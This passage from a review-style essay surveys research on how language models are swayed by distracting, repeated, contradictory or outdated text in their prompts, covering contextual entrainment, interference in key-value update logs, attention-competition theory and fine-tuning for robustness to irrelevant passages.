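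Pradhan and Goley also tried listing the exact statistical checks in the prompt. They conclude that this produced only blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted the impossible figures less also trusted valid figures less. But the effect looks somewhat selective in Opus 4.5, whose index fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and in GPT-5.4, whose index fell by 0.22 and 0.04. Technical jargon from the wrong field had very little influence on the estimates. The models seem to respond to whether a method sounds right for the question, which takes more than recognising technical vocabulary but doesn't require checking the numbers.

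Official-looking text can have a similar effect. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), misleading legal citations drew models away from correct answers, and larger models were more likely to rationalise the false authority. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a study in which models acting as judges moved their scores towards earlier ones in the prompt, despite an instruction to disregard them. But models don't follow every cue. In another study the paper describes, such judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

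### Words that gain probability by appearing

Contextual entrainment is a purer test of the surface-form view because a random word, unlike a fabricated statistic, doesn't resemble evidence. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues placed a sentence or a single word before a simple factual query, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and compared the probabilities of the next word with and without that addition. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B over 15 kinds of fact, including capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit.

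| Opening | Example | Probability of the opening's word | Probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | On the inside, bananas are white. | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Unrelated fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random word | Promotion | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

An unrelated fact made its own word about 30 times as likely, but the word's probability was still 0.25%. Related facts also helped the correct word, probably by showing what kind of answer the query needed. When nothing came before "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model's top continuations included "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russian in Russia, they shifted to Spanish.

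False openings had a stronger effect than true ones. "On the inside, bananas are green" raises the probability of "green" more than the true version raises the probability of "white", although neither sentence mentions mangoes. The weighing view does not obviously explain this. Niu and colleagues found entrainment in all five models they tested (GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters).

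To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the switches to widen the correct word's lead over the word from the opening while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capitals, this training selected 36 heads. The researchers tested the result on facts they had not used in training.

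In one example, the prompt falsely stated that Moscow was the capital of Germany and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most likely next words. With the 36 heads switched off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. Across all the test questions about capitals, the word from the opening statement had an average rank of 1,757 without that statement and 37.5 with it. Switching off the heads moved the average back to 1,290, which is good evidence that they help cause entrainment.

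However, the set of heads varies. Searches using other kinds of fact found sets of 30 to 110 heads. Five searches for the capitals heads also gave different results, with any two sharing 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 3% to 5%, so the searches were not just selecting heads at random, but other heads may be able to do the same job.

Switching off the capitals heads had little effect on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation. Its effects on other facts were less clear. When only the model's first choice counted, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 54.5% for the countries of landmarks and rose from 37.0% to 60.3% for national languages. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unstable because some questions have several good answers. They prefer to check whether a correct word appears anywhere in the model's top three or ten choices.

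### From single words to whole sentences

Liu and Chu extended the measurement to sentences in June 2026. They made the model write out a sentence $c$ from the prompt as its reply to the question $q$, and averaged the shift in log-probability over the sentence's tokens:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\Big[\log p(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log p(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, $c_i$ is the $i$-th token, and $c_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. The average was 2.02 across base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. (A base model is trained only to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests.) Since $e^{2.02}$ is about 7.5, a typical token of the sentence became about 7.5 times as likely.

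That figure probably overstates the effect of mere presence, because the sentence measure also includes sequence copying. Once a model has written "Paris is part of", a matching sentence in the prompt makes "France" easy to predict. Niu and colleagues treat this copying as separate from entrainment, which needs no matching phrase.

On average, the six models answered 74.1% of questions correctly with no added sentence, but only 55.9% when a true sentence about something else came first, such as one about Paris before a question about Tokyo. Most of this drop came from the base models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7% in its base version but only from 79.2% to 73.0% in its instruction-tuned version, and the tuned Mistral model didn't get worse. False sentences about the subject itself, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered the average further, to 46.5%. The weighing view also predicts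 a drop from false sentences, so the true sentences better distinguish the two views, and they lowered the tuned models' accuracy relatively little.

Liu and Chu also asked models for opinions, using questions from the World Values Survey. When a model's answer without added text was on the opposing side of an issue, it stayed on that side 54.9% of the time after a supporting statement about another issue, and only 63.6% of the time after an opposing one. The added statements made the opinions unstable, but mostly not by moving them towards the side the statement took.

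Unlike the earlier work, this study found some heads that mattered across many kinds of fact. Switching off these shared heads, 2% to 4% of the total, cut the average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it almost unchanged. Switching off the shared heads also raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5% on prompts with a distracting sentence, but lowered it by 2.3 points on prompts without one.

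Making models larger doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a word's presence in the prompt raised its raw score, before softmax. Across the Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the rise for a false answer stated in the prompt shrank from 9.69 to 2.30, while the rise for a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97. Both trends fitted a power law, $E(N) = aN^b$, where $E$ is the rise and $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $b$ was −0.33 for false answers and 0.22 for random words, so a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the rise for a false answer to a little under half and multiplies the rise for a random word by about 1.6.

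Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying and at using what they know to filter out false claims, but that this knowledge doesn't help them filter out a meaningless word. If so, the weighing and surface-form views each describe part of what happens. Liu and Chu found a different pattern for whole sentences. Entrainment generally fell as model size increased, from 3.91 to 3.35 across the Qwen3 family on the opinion questions, but it rose slightly for false factual statements.

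### Three capitals of an invented country

Entrainment studies mostly use short prompts. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. For example, one statement named Dralveth as the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country, while the others named Fyrundell and Zequarith. Other questions used the same names for a treaty and a biological genus. The researchers varied the order of the statements, their placement in the document, and whether the surrounding article was on a related topic. Each statement appeared once, twice or five times. No answer was correct, so a careful reader would have pointed out the contradiction.

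The ten models in the main experiment gave a single name in 82.6% of replies, mentioned more than one in 14.2%, and declined or expressed uncertainty in 3.1%. Gemma 2 9B gave a single name 98.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5 32B did so 64.6% of the time. Even Qwen explained its choices inconsistently, citing recency in one document and repetition in another. In a trial of 50 documents, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and typically refused to choose, so Kurfalı and Östling left them out of the main experiment, partly to save money.

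For the eight open models, the researchers took the name with the highest probability as the model's choice. They then fitted a regression that gives each statement a weight $w$, and predicts that the model will choose statement $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}$$

A statement's weight is the product of the odds ratios for its features. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. The table gives three of these ratios for a baseline arrangement, in which the statements appear together at the start of an unrelated article and the question asks for the capital. Values between 0.77 and 1.45 are not statistically significant.

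| Model | Five copies rather than one | Third rather than first | Zequarith rather than Dralveth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.19 | 0.77 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.64 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.00 | 6.23 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.89 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.66 | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.29 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.34 | 0.22 | 1.05 |

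Repeating a statement made every model more likely to select it. If the three statements were otherwise equal, a ratio of 8.00 would raise the repeated statement's chance of selection from 33% to 80%, and Llama 3.1 8B's ratio would raise it to 97%. The surrounding text changed the size of the effect. When the statements appeared within a related article, the ratio for five copies fell to about 8 for Gemma 2 9B but rose to about 5 for Llama 3.3 70B.

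The paper's abstract also reports a bias towards recent statements, but the detailed results show no general one. Being third hurt a statement's chances in three models and helped in one. The last statement did much better when the three were spread out near the end of the document, where Gemma 2 27B chose it 96% of the time. (Experiments designed specifically to test order give a clearer picture.)

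The preference for particular names is probably the hardest result to explain as weighing evidence, because the names are meaningless. Llama 3.1 8B's ratios imply that, other things being equal, it would choose Dralveth as the capital 67% of the time and Zequarith 5%. The preference also depended on the topic. In Qwen2.5 32B, Zequarith's ratio was 0.36 as a capital and about 1.5 as a genus.

OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities needed for this analysis, so the researchers used written answers for the two small commercial models. With five copies, the ratio was 28.39 for GPT-4o-mini and 9.96 for GPT-4.1-nano. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Llama 3.3 70B's ratio was 138.50 when calculated from written answers and 2.34 when calculated from probabilities, and across the open models the two methods agreed on the chosen name only 67.9% of the time.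 The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The effect also appeared in a test of four models with real countries as rival winners of the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest.

### Copying is also how models read

Models need to copy from the prompt for tasks such as reporting a reading from a patient's log, so a tendency to copy isn't a defect in itself. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) attributes models' ability to find facts in long texts mainly to a set of attention heads that copy from input to output. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) reports that long answers became less faithful to the supplied text as researchers switched off more of these heads. Switching off other heads at random had no significant effect.

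The heads that cause entrainment may be different from the ones that take answers from a document, in which case a model could lose the bias and still read well. The existing tests can't settle this, because neither study checked whether a model could still take an answer from a document with its entrainment heads turned off. Niu and colleagues tested factual recall, arithmetic, spelling and translation, and the added sentence in Liu and Chu's experiments never contained the correct answer. If a model couldn't read answers without those heads, entrainment might be unavoidable in any model that can use a document.

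Entrainment doesn't always change the answer, either. The correct word kept an average rank of 1.00 in the questions about capitals, even as the word from the opening climbed.

The documents about the three invented capitals gave no reason to prefer any of the names, so a model that picked one had to rely on something arbitrary, and the most frequent name is a reasonable guess. A bias toward the most frequent name might disappear when the model has a better basis for choosing. For example, a question about a patient's *latest* blood pressure gives the model a reason to choose the discharge reading over the triage reading, and the experiment doesn't show that five copies of the triage reading would change that choice. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models preferred more credible sources, though repetition could reverse that preference.

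This reply is weaker against Pradhan and Goley's results. An impossible confidence interval is a good reason to distrust a source, and all six models nearly always identified the flaw in the retention example when they reviewed the claim alone. In the group chats, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned that interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the source about half the time or more.

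## The view that similar entries compete for limited retrieval capacity

Unlike a source that reports an impossible confidence interval, a patient's log usually gives a model no reason for distrust, because every reading was accurate when a nurse wrote it down. On the competition view, models still make mistakes with such logs because the entries are similar and a model can distinguish only a limited number of them. Supporters hold that this limit is separate from the size of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model accepts. If so, a log could fill a small part of the window and still contain too many old readings for the model to pick out the current one.

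### Forty-six values to keep track of

Wang and Sun tested this with a stream of entries, each consisting of a category (the key) and a word that belongs to it (the value), such as "landform: moraine". Each of the 46 keys received between 3 and 400 values in turn. The researchers shuffled the entries so that no key came up twice in a row. They named the keys in the prompt before and after the stream, then asked for the current value of every key.

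The patient log works as a small version, with three keys and three values each:

> pressure 120; pulse 88; oxygen 97; pressure 128; oxygen 95; pulse 84; oxygen 96; pressure 125; pulse 90

The correct reply is pressure 125, pulse 90 and oxygen 96. A model that gives 128, 90 and 96 scores two out of three, and its error is giving an old value for the right key. Giving 90 for the pressure would instead mean it had mixed up two keys. Six of the nine entries here are out of date. In the largest version of the real test, all but 46 of the 18,400 entries were out of date.

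Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of $n$, the number of values per key:

$$A(n) \approx a - b \log n$$

On such a line, accuracy falls by the same number of percentage points each time $n$ doubles. A model that went from 100% at 3 values to 0% at 400 would lose about 14 points with each doubling and fall to 50% by 35 values. Wang and Sun found this pattern in models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, though accuracy declined more slowly in the larger ones. At 400 values per key, the largest models kept relatively high accuracy, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero.

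Most of the wrong answers were earlier values of the right key. With few updates, they were values from just before the current one. As the number of updates grew, the wrong answers came from further back in the stream. With the most updates, the models increasingly gave words that had never appeared in the stream, along with many of the earliest values.

In a regression across 30 models, model size predicted how well a model handled similar entries (p = 0.005), but the length of its context window did not (p = 0.886). This is the most direct support for treating the limit on retrieval capacity as separate from the context window.

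Telling the models to ignore old values barely helped. Instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art", placed partway through the stream, raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. A fake exchange worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, a made-up answer, and a request to track a new batch 120 updates before the end. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45 without the exchange. This suggests that models can discount old entries given the right cue, although *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the whole problem to attention having no mechanism for suppressing outdated entries. The softmax formula also allows suppression, since an entry with a low enough score gets almost no attention.

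The order of the entries also mattered. When the updates came in a strict sequence instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly to near zero. Larger models within a family had higher thresholds, and Wang and Sun interpret the drop as a hard capacity limit. But below the threshold, models made almost no errors even with numbers of old values that clearly lowered accuracy in a shuffled stream. The number of competing entries therefore can't be the only thing that uses up capacity. The shuffled version also requires more searching than Wang and Sun acknowledge. With 46 keys in random order, a reader starting from the end has to go back about 200 entries, on average, to find the latest value of every key.

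### More questions about the same log

A longer log contains more old values but also more text, so the first experiment can't separate their effects. As a control, Wang and Sun kept the log at a fixed length, with 46 keys and either 125 or 350 values per key, and varied how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right when asked about two keys and less than 5% when asked about all 46. The log was the same length both times, so its length can't explain the drop.

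However, the number of old values also stayed the same, and only the number of answers Maverick had to give in a single reply changed. Each of the two keys had at least 124 old values, and Maverick still found the current ones. The control therefore rules out length as the cause of the errors but doesn't show that old values cause them. The limit may have more to do with answering 46 questions at once, and the main experiment has the same problem.

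Wang and Sun argue that every kind of load draws on one shared resource, citing a further test in which they made each value longer. With 20 updates per key, every model's accuracy fell below 40% when values went from one word to ten. But a longer answer also gives more chances for a copying error, which weakens this evidence. A model that copied each word correctly 90% of the time would get only 35% of ten-word values right, even without competition.

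Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Context Changes*. They asked for one value at a time and used unrelated lines to keep the prompt length constant. In prompts of 20 lines, Qwen2.5-7B was right 91% of the time with two old values and 51% with eight. It made no errors when the variable had no old values. Of its 333 errors across all lengths, 331 were old values of the right variable. So old values cause errors by themselves, at least in a small model answering a single question.

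Guo and colleagues also give a simple formula for this competition. Suppose the current value's attention score exceeds that of each old value by $\Delta$, the softmax is the standard one, and the model copies a value with a probability equal to its share of attention. With $k$ old values, the probability of copying the current one is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a lead of $\Delta = 3$, this gives 95% for one old value, 50% for 20 and 5% for 400. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of $k$, and its middle is nearly straight, which may be why Wang and Sun's results look log-linear. The model has one layer and one kind of error, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

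Newer models can handle far more old values. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o returned one of them in 32 of 36 scenarios, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly. These three models reasoned at greater length before answering. Wang and Sun had found no general benefit from reasoning in models of early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, but those models often reached their output limit by about 100 updates.

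Guo and colleagues did find logs on which stronger models often fail. Each log listed 2,048 operations, many of which moved parcels or software files among 16 slots, and the model had to say what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, although both were always right when the prompt gave the final contents. Competition between similar entries may contribute to the errors, but the model also has to trace an item through many moves. In one case, Opus followed 210 moves correctly and then misread one.

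### The first value or the last

Wang and Sun only asked for current values. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) also tested retroactive interference. They gave 39 models identical streams with 46 keys, each appearing between 3 and 300 times. In one version of the question, they asked for the first value of every key (120, 88 and 97 in the small log above), and in the other they asked for the last.

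When each key appeared three times, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. Accuracy for the first value was still 96.0% at 50 appearances, then fell to 72.9% at 100 and 24.6% at 300. Accuracy for the last value fell to 3% at 300.

To summarise a model's results in one number per question, Chattaraj and Raj calculate an endurance score, the area under its accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale:

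$$\text{score} = \int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\, d\big(\log_{10}(N+1)\big)$$

$A(N)$ is the percentage correct when each key appears $N$ times. Because of the logarithm, the range from 3 to 30 appearances has about the same weight as the range from 30 to 300. A perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher for the first value than for the last, but the gap varied widely.

| Model | First-value score | Last-value score |
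|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 178.3 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as good with last values as with first ones, so the gap isn't an unavoidable property of the transformer. The result for o1 is harder to interpret. Its score of 22.0 is what a model would get with perfect accuracy at 3 appearances and zero accuracy from 10 onwards, assuming straight lines between the tested levels. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, also scored 22.0. Such a sudden drop looks more like a failure to give usable answers than like gradual competition from nine old values.

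Other results suggest that models sometimes failed at the task as a whole. At 200 or more appearances, last-value accuracy tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on the stream. Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to winner-take-all competition in attention. But if each key had its own competition, good and bad outcomes should average out over 46 keys.

The mix of errors differed less between first and last values than the paper's conclusions imply. For first values, 50.8% of errors were failures to produce any value and 46.0% were other values of the same key. For last values, the figures were 42.5% and 56.1%. Chattaraj and Raj describe interference with first values as passive and interference with last values as active, but both types of error were common in both cases. Invented values made up less than 1% of errors, whereas Wang and Sun found that they became common at high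 counts.

The studies also disagree about which old values models return. When each key appeared three times, Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong answers to the last-value question came mostly from the start of the stream. Guo and colleagues found that models tended to return the most recent old value, and with 64 old values, all seven of GPT-4o's errors were one of the latest two. Wang and Sun found that models returned recent values when a key had few values and early ones when it had many.

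Part of the advantage for first values may come from the layout. Chattaraj and Raj describe the stream as 46 initial pairs plus the updates, which suggests that all the first values appeared together at the top. A model could then answer the first-value question by copying one block of text, while the last values were scattered among outdated ones.

### Does a larger model have more capacity?

Model size explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% in last-value scores, and the 6% was not statistically significant. Wang and Sun had reached the opposite conclusion about last values, with size and window length together explaining 26% of the variation. Chattaraj and Raj point out that their own sample included more mixture-of-experts models, whose total size overstates their effective capacity because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

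A more basic problem is that many of the companies keep their models' sizes secret, and some of Chattaraj and Raj's estimates are implausible. They give GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5-nano the same 2.5 trillion parameters. Wang and Sun's finding that size helps seems more reliable because they restricted their regression to open models and left out reasoning models, although they sorted the models into only four size classes.

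Some of the first-value results also need checking. The paper reports that GPT-5 was 38% accurate at 300 appearances, which would limit its score to about 182 even if it were perfect at every lower level, but its reported score is 186.4. Llama 3.2 3B was supposedly 0% accurate at 3 appearances and 76% accurate at 300.

Chattaraj and Raj conclude that the two kinds of interference involve distinct mechanisms, partly because the two scores were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21). With 39 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so a moderate correlation remains possible. They acknowledge that behavioural data alone can't rule out a single process with two bottlenecks.

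### The comparison with human memory

Both papers contrast models with people. According to Wang and Sun, people's recall of the latest value levels off as old values accumulate, because people can detach outdated associations, whereas the models' accuracy keeps falling. According to Chattaraj and Raj, new material usually disrupts people's memory of old material more than old material disrupts their memory of new material, but every model tested showed the opposite pattern.

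Neither team tested people, so both comparisons take their human results from earlier psychology experiments. The classic design that Chattaraj and Raj adapted pairs each cue with one word and later with another. The closest match to that design is the test with three appearances, where the models did equally well on first and last values. The reversal appears only with many more updates. Chattaraj and Raj note that the human pattern depends on the design, and that extended practice with the old material can reverse it.

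The memory demands also differ, because people in these experiments have to recall material they can no longer see, while a model can attend to the entire log as it answers. A person with a printout of the log could find the latest blood pressure by reading up from the bottom, so the human results may be a poor guide to how people would do on the models' version of the task.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) makes a closer comparison using the N-back task, a standard test of working memory. A person sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. People do worse as N grows, and they most often report false matches for lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. Gong found both patterns in 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At N = 2, the median model wrongly reported a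 match for 79% of lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. This makes a similarity between people and models more plausible, but similar errors can have different causes.

### Why the highest competing score keeps rising

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why competition should get worse as entries accumulate. They treat each distractor's attention score as a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. As distractors are added, a typical score stays near 0, but the highest score tends to rise because each extra draw is another chance of an unusually large one.

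Suppose the evidence loses whenever any distractor scores above some threshold $b$. It survives only if all $N$ distractors fall below that threshold, which has probability

$$P(\text{all below } b) = \Phi(b/\sigma)^N$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. With a threshold of three standard deviations, $\Phi(3)$ is 0.99865. The evidence then survives 87% of the time against 100 distractors, 26% of the time against 1,000, and almost never against 10,000.

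The size of the lead the evidence needs follows from how quickly the bell curve thins out. Measured in standard deviations, the number of distractors scoring above $x$ is very roughly $N e^{-x^2/2}$. The highest score lies near the point where that number falls to one, and solving $N e^{-x^2/2} = 1$ gives

$$x = \sqrt{2 \log N}$$

The required lead is therefore about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million. It grows slowly, but any fixed lead will be too small if there are enough distractors.

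The full theorem puts a ceiling on accuracy, $A_N$. Let $\gamma$ be the highest score the evidence can get and $\tau$ the softmax temperature, which controls how sharply attention favours high scores. Let $\rho$ be the share of attention below which the model does no better than some base accuracy $a_0$. Any distractor that scores above $b = \gamma + \tau \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ pushes the evidence below that share, so the ceiling is

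$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$$

The ceiling is based on only the strongest competitor, so a lead of order $\sqrt{\log N}$ is necessary but may not be enough. To outweigh very many distractors combined, the evidence needs the larger lead of order $\log N$ given in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*.

$N$ is the number of distractors that actually compete, which may be much smaller than the number of tokens. Ghaffari and colleagues found that the bell-curve assumption doesn't hold exactly in Gemma 3 4B or Llama 3 8B. The highest score for a distracting sentence was still within 7% of $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ in Llama, but in Gemma with 50 distractors it was 4.18 instead of the predicted 2.80. Old blood-pressure readings probably fit the assumptions even less well, because they share a label and their scores are unlikely to be independent.

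The tests of the theory's predictions are small. In one, GPT-4o had to find a fact among sentences from a novel and several decoys. It answered correctly in all 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences and in 8 of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. The drop was only two answers, and it did not grow beyond 300 sentences.

Another test held the context at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. All of Claude Sonnet 4's answers were correct when the other records were about unrelated objects, but 88.9% were correct when those records used the same sentence template for different people. All were correct again when those people shared the right person's surname. Competition therefore depends on more than how similar the names look, but the drop was four errors in 36 answers, and more than a third of all calls to Claude failed.

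The largest drop in accuracy is better explained by guessing than by competition between entries. Ghaffari and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B a sentence stating a secret code, among 50 other sentences. Accuracy fell to 67% when one of the others had the same wording but a different number, to 33% with two such decoys and to 7% with five. Nothing in the prompt marked which code was right, so guessing among them would give 50%, 33% and 17%. Gemma's results are close to these rates, given that each condition had only 15 trials.

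Similar entries may do little harm when they have a distinguishing feature. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) predicted that accuracy would fall as similar facts accumulated in the prompt, but found that models could distinguish even very similar facts if each had a unique identifier. Entries in an update log have no such identifier, because the old and current values share a key and differ only in position.

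### Finding the entry and using it

Gong's experiments suggest that low attention scores, the cause proposed by the extreme-value account, are only part of the problem. On most missed matches, the models' attention was already on the right letter. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised sensitivity (how well a model separates matches from non-matches) by a median of just 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters from the model's internal state raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Gong concludes that these models can find the right item, but that the content of other items gets mixed into the decision.

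Guo and colleagues had more success by raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones, which improved accuracy by 45 to 79 percentage points in five small open models. The two results are compatible, because sharpening only exaggerates the differences already present in a head's attention, while this intervention moves attention from the old values to the current one. A simpler version of the intervention did almost nothing for Qwen2.5-14B. In both studies, the researchers had to identify the right item in advance, so the experiments help locate the problem more than they solve it.

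In either case, storage doesn't seem to be the limit. When Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value, a simple classifier reading its internal state still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, so the information was there but the model didn't use it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured capacity without any updates. They listed pairs of names and tasks, with each name appearing once, and then asked for one person's task, which avoids the problem of requesting 46 answers at once. They defined capacity as the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so a model ten times larger could handle about 6.6 times as many pairs.

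Size mattered less consistently in a broader comparison of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Capacity in the Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 3B reached the test's maximum of 24. Median capacity was 3 pairs for models with pre-2023 training recipes and 16 for those with newer recipes. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no such difference among the smaller models after adjusting for size, but only three of those models had a newer recipe. If the broader comparison is right, the number of entries a model can keep apart depends heavily on its training.

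## The view that robustness depends on training and on the task set

Supporters of the training-and-task view go further than Ravulapalli and Chadha's comparison of training recipes. They argue that models mishandle cluttered text mainly because they weren't trained on it or told how to handle it. Longpre and colleagues found some support for this in 2021, when they added passages with swapped names to the training data and their model almost stopped giving memorized answers. But a model that learns to follow every passage will also follow bad ones.

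### Teaching a model to ignore bad passages

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* that language models are originally trained without retrieved passages, so bad ones can be expected to cause trouble. In one of their examples, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered correctly on its own when asked who plays Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital*, but got the question wrong when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a different character.

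To teach the model to handle unhelpful passages, they put one passage before each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. The passage was equally likely to be Google's top result, a low-ranked result, or a passage fetched for another question. The model trained only on the correct final answers, with no labels showing which passages were useful.

The resulting model answered 33.8% of the test questions correctly when given random passages, close to the 34.1% for a version trained and tested with no passages. With Google's top result, it scored 45.7%, compared with 46.3% for a version trained only on top results. So the model had learned to ignore bad passages with little loss in its ability to use good ones. Size alone wasn't enough to achieve this, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without fine-tuning scored at most 42.4% with the top result.

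The mixture of passages accounts for only part of the improvement, though. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model scored between 17.2% and 28.2% with random passages, depending on the worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning without passages raised the score to 31.1%, so the mixture added only the last 2.7 points. The lowest score before fine-tuning came when every worked example included a highly relevant passage, and the highest came when none of them included a passage. Six examples were apparently enough to make the model more likely to rely on whatever passage it was given.

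Yoran and colleagues also tried the explicit approach, using a small separate model to judge whether the passage supported the answer. With random passages, this raised the lowest of those scores from 17.2% to 29.4%, about the same as with no passage. But the check rejected many useful passages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions each require several facts, it lowered the best score with Google's top results from 56.0 to 39.9.

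Shen and colleagues tested the implicit approach more widely, on five open models and five question sets. They measured recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply. For each distractor, they used the passage from a search engine's top ten results that overlapped least with the correct answer. The table shows recall for their largest open model, Vicuna-33B, on AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

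| Passages used in fine-tuning | Tested with the right passage | Tested with a distracting passage |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74.8 | 53.3 |
| Right passages only | 75.1 | 20.2 |
| 20% distracting | 74.1 | 51.3 |
| 50% distracting | 74.6 | 53.1 |

A version of the model fine-tuned and tested without passages scored 53.9, so a distracting passage did almost no harm after training on an even mix. But the model had done just as well with distracting passages before any fine-tuning. Training only on right passages made it worse at handling distracting ones, and adding distracting passages to the training prevented this. Other models did improve with fine-tuning. Vicuna-13B's recall with a distracting passage rose from 30.0 before fine-tuning to 44.1 after training on the even mix. Both results support the training view, since the choice of training passages alone could make a model much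 better or much worse on the same test.

The instruction may have helped too. Whenever Shen and colleagues included a passage in the prompt, they told the model that the passage might not be helpful and that it should fall back on its own knowledge if so. They suggest that this is why their models lost less accuracy before fine-tuning than models in earlier studies.

Training on the even mix worked less well on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from at least two passages, Vicuna-33B scored 15.3 with distracting passages and 22.8 without them. On questions that continued a conversation, it scored 44.6 with distracting passages and 48.6 without them. Each test set had only 200 questions, so small differences mean little, and the models date from 2023.

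It's also unclear how far this robustness carries over to new kinds of question. Yoran and colleagues trained a model on two sets of multi-step questions and tested it on a third, Bamboogle, which has about 120 questions. With random passages, it scored 43.6, compared with 29.8 for a model trained without passages. But the original model, with no fine-tuning and no passages, scored 47.4. The training data for multi-step questions also included intermediate questions and answers written by GPT-3, as well as final answers.

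Most importantly, these distractors mostly lacked the correct answer rather than supporting a wrong one. Some did support a wrong answer. When a low-ranked passage led the untrained model into an error on Natural Questions, the passage contained the model's wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for random passages. But the models learned to fall back on trained knowledge when a passage didn't help. That doesn't help with a patient's log, about which the model has no trained knowledge, or with two relevant documents that contradict each other.

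### Training on contradictions and outdated entries

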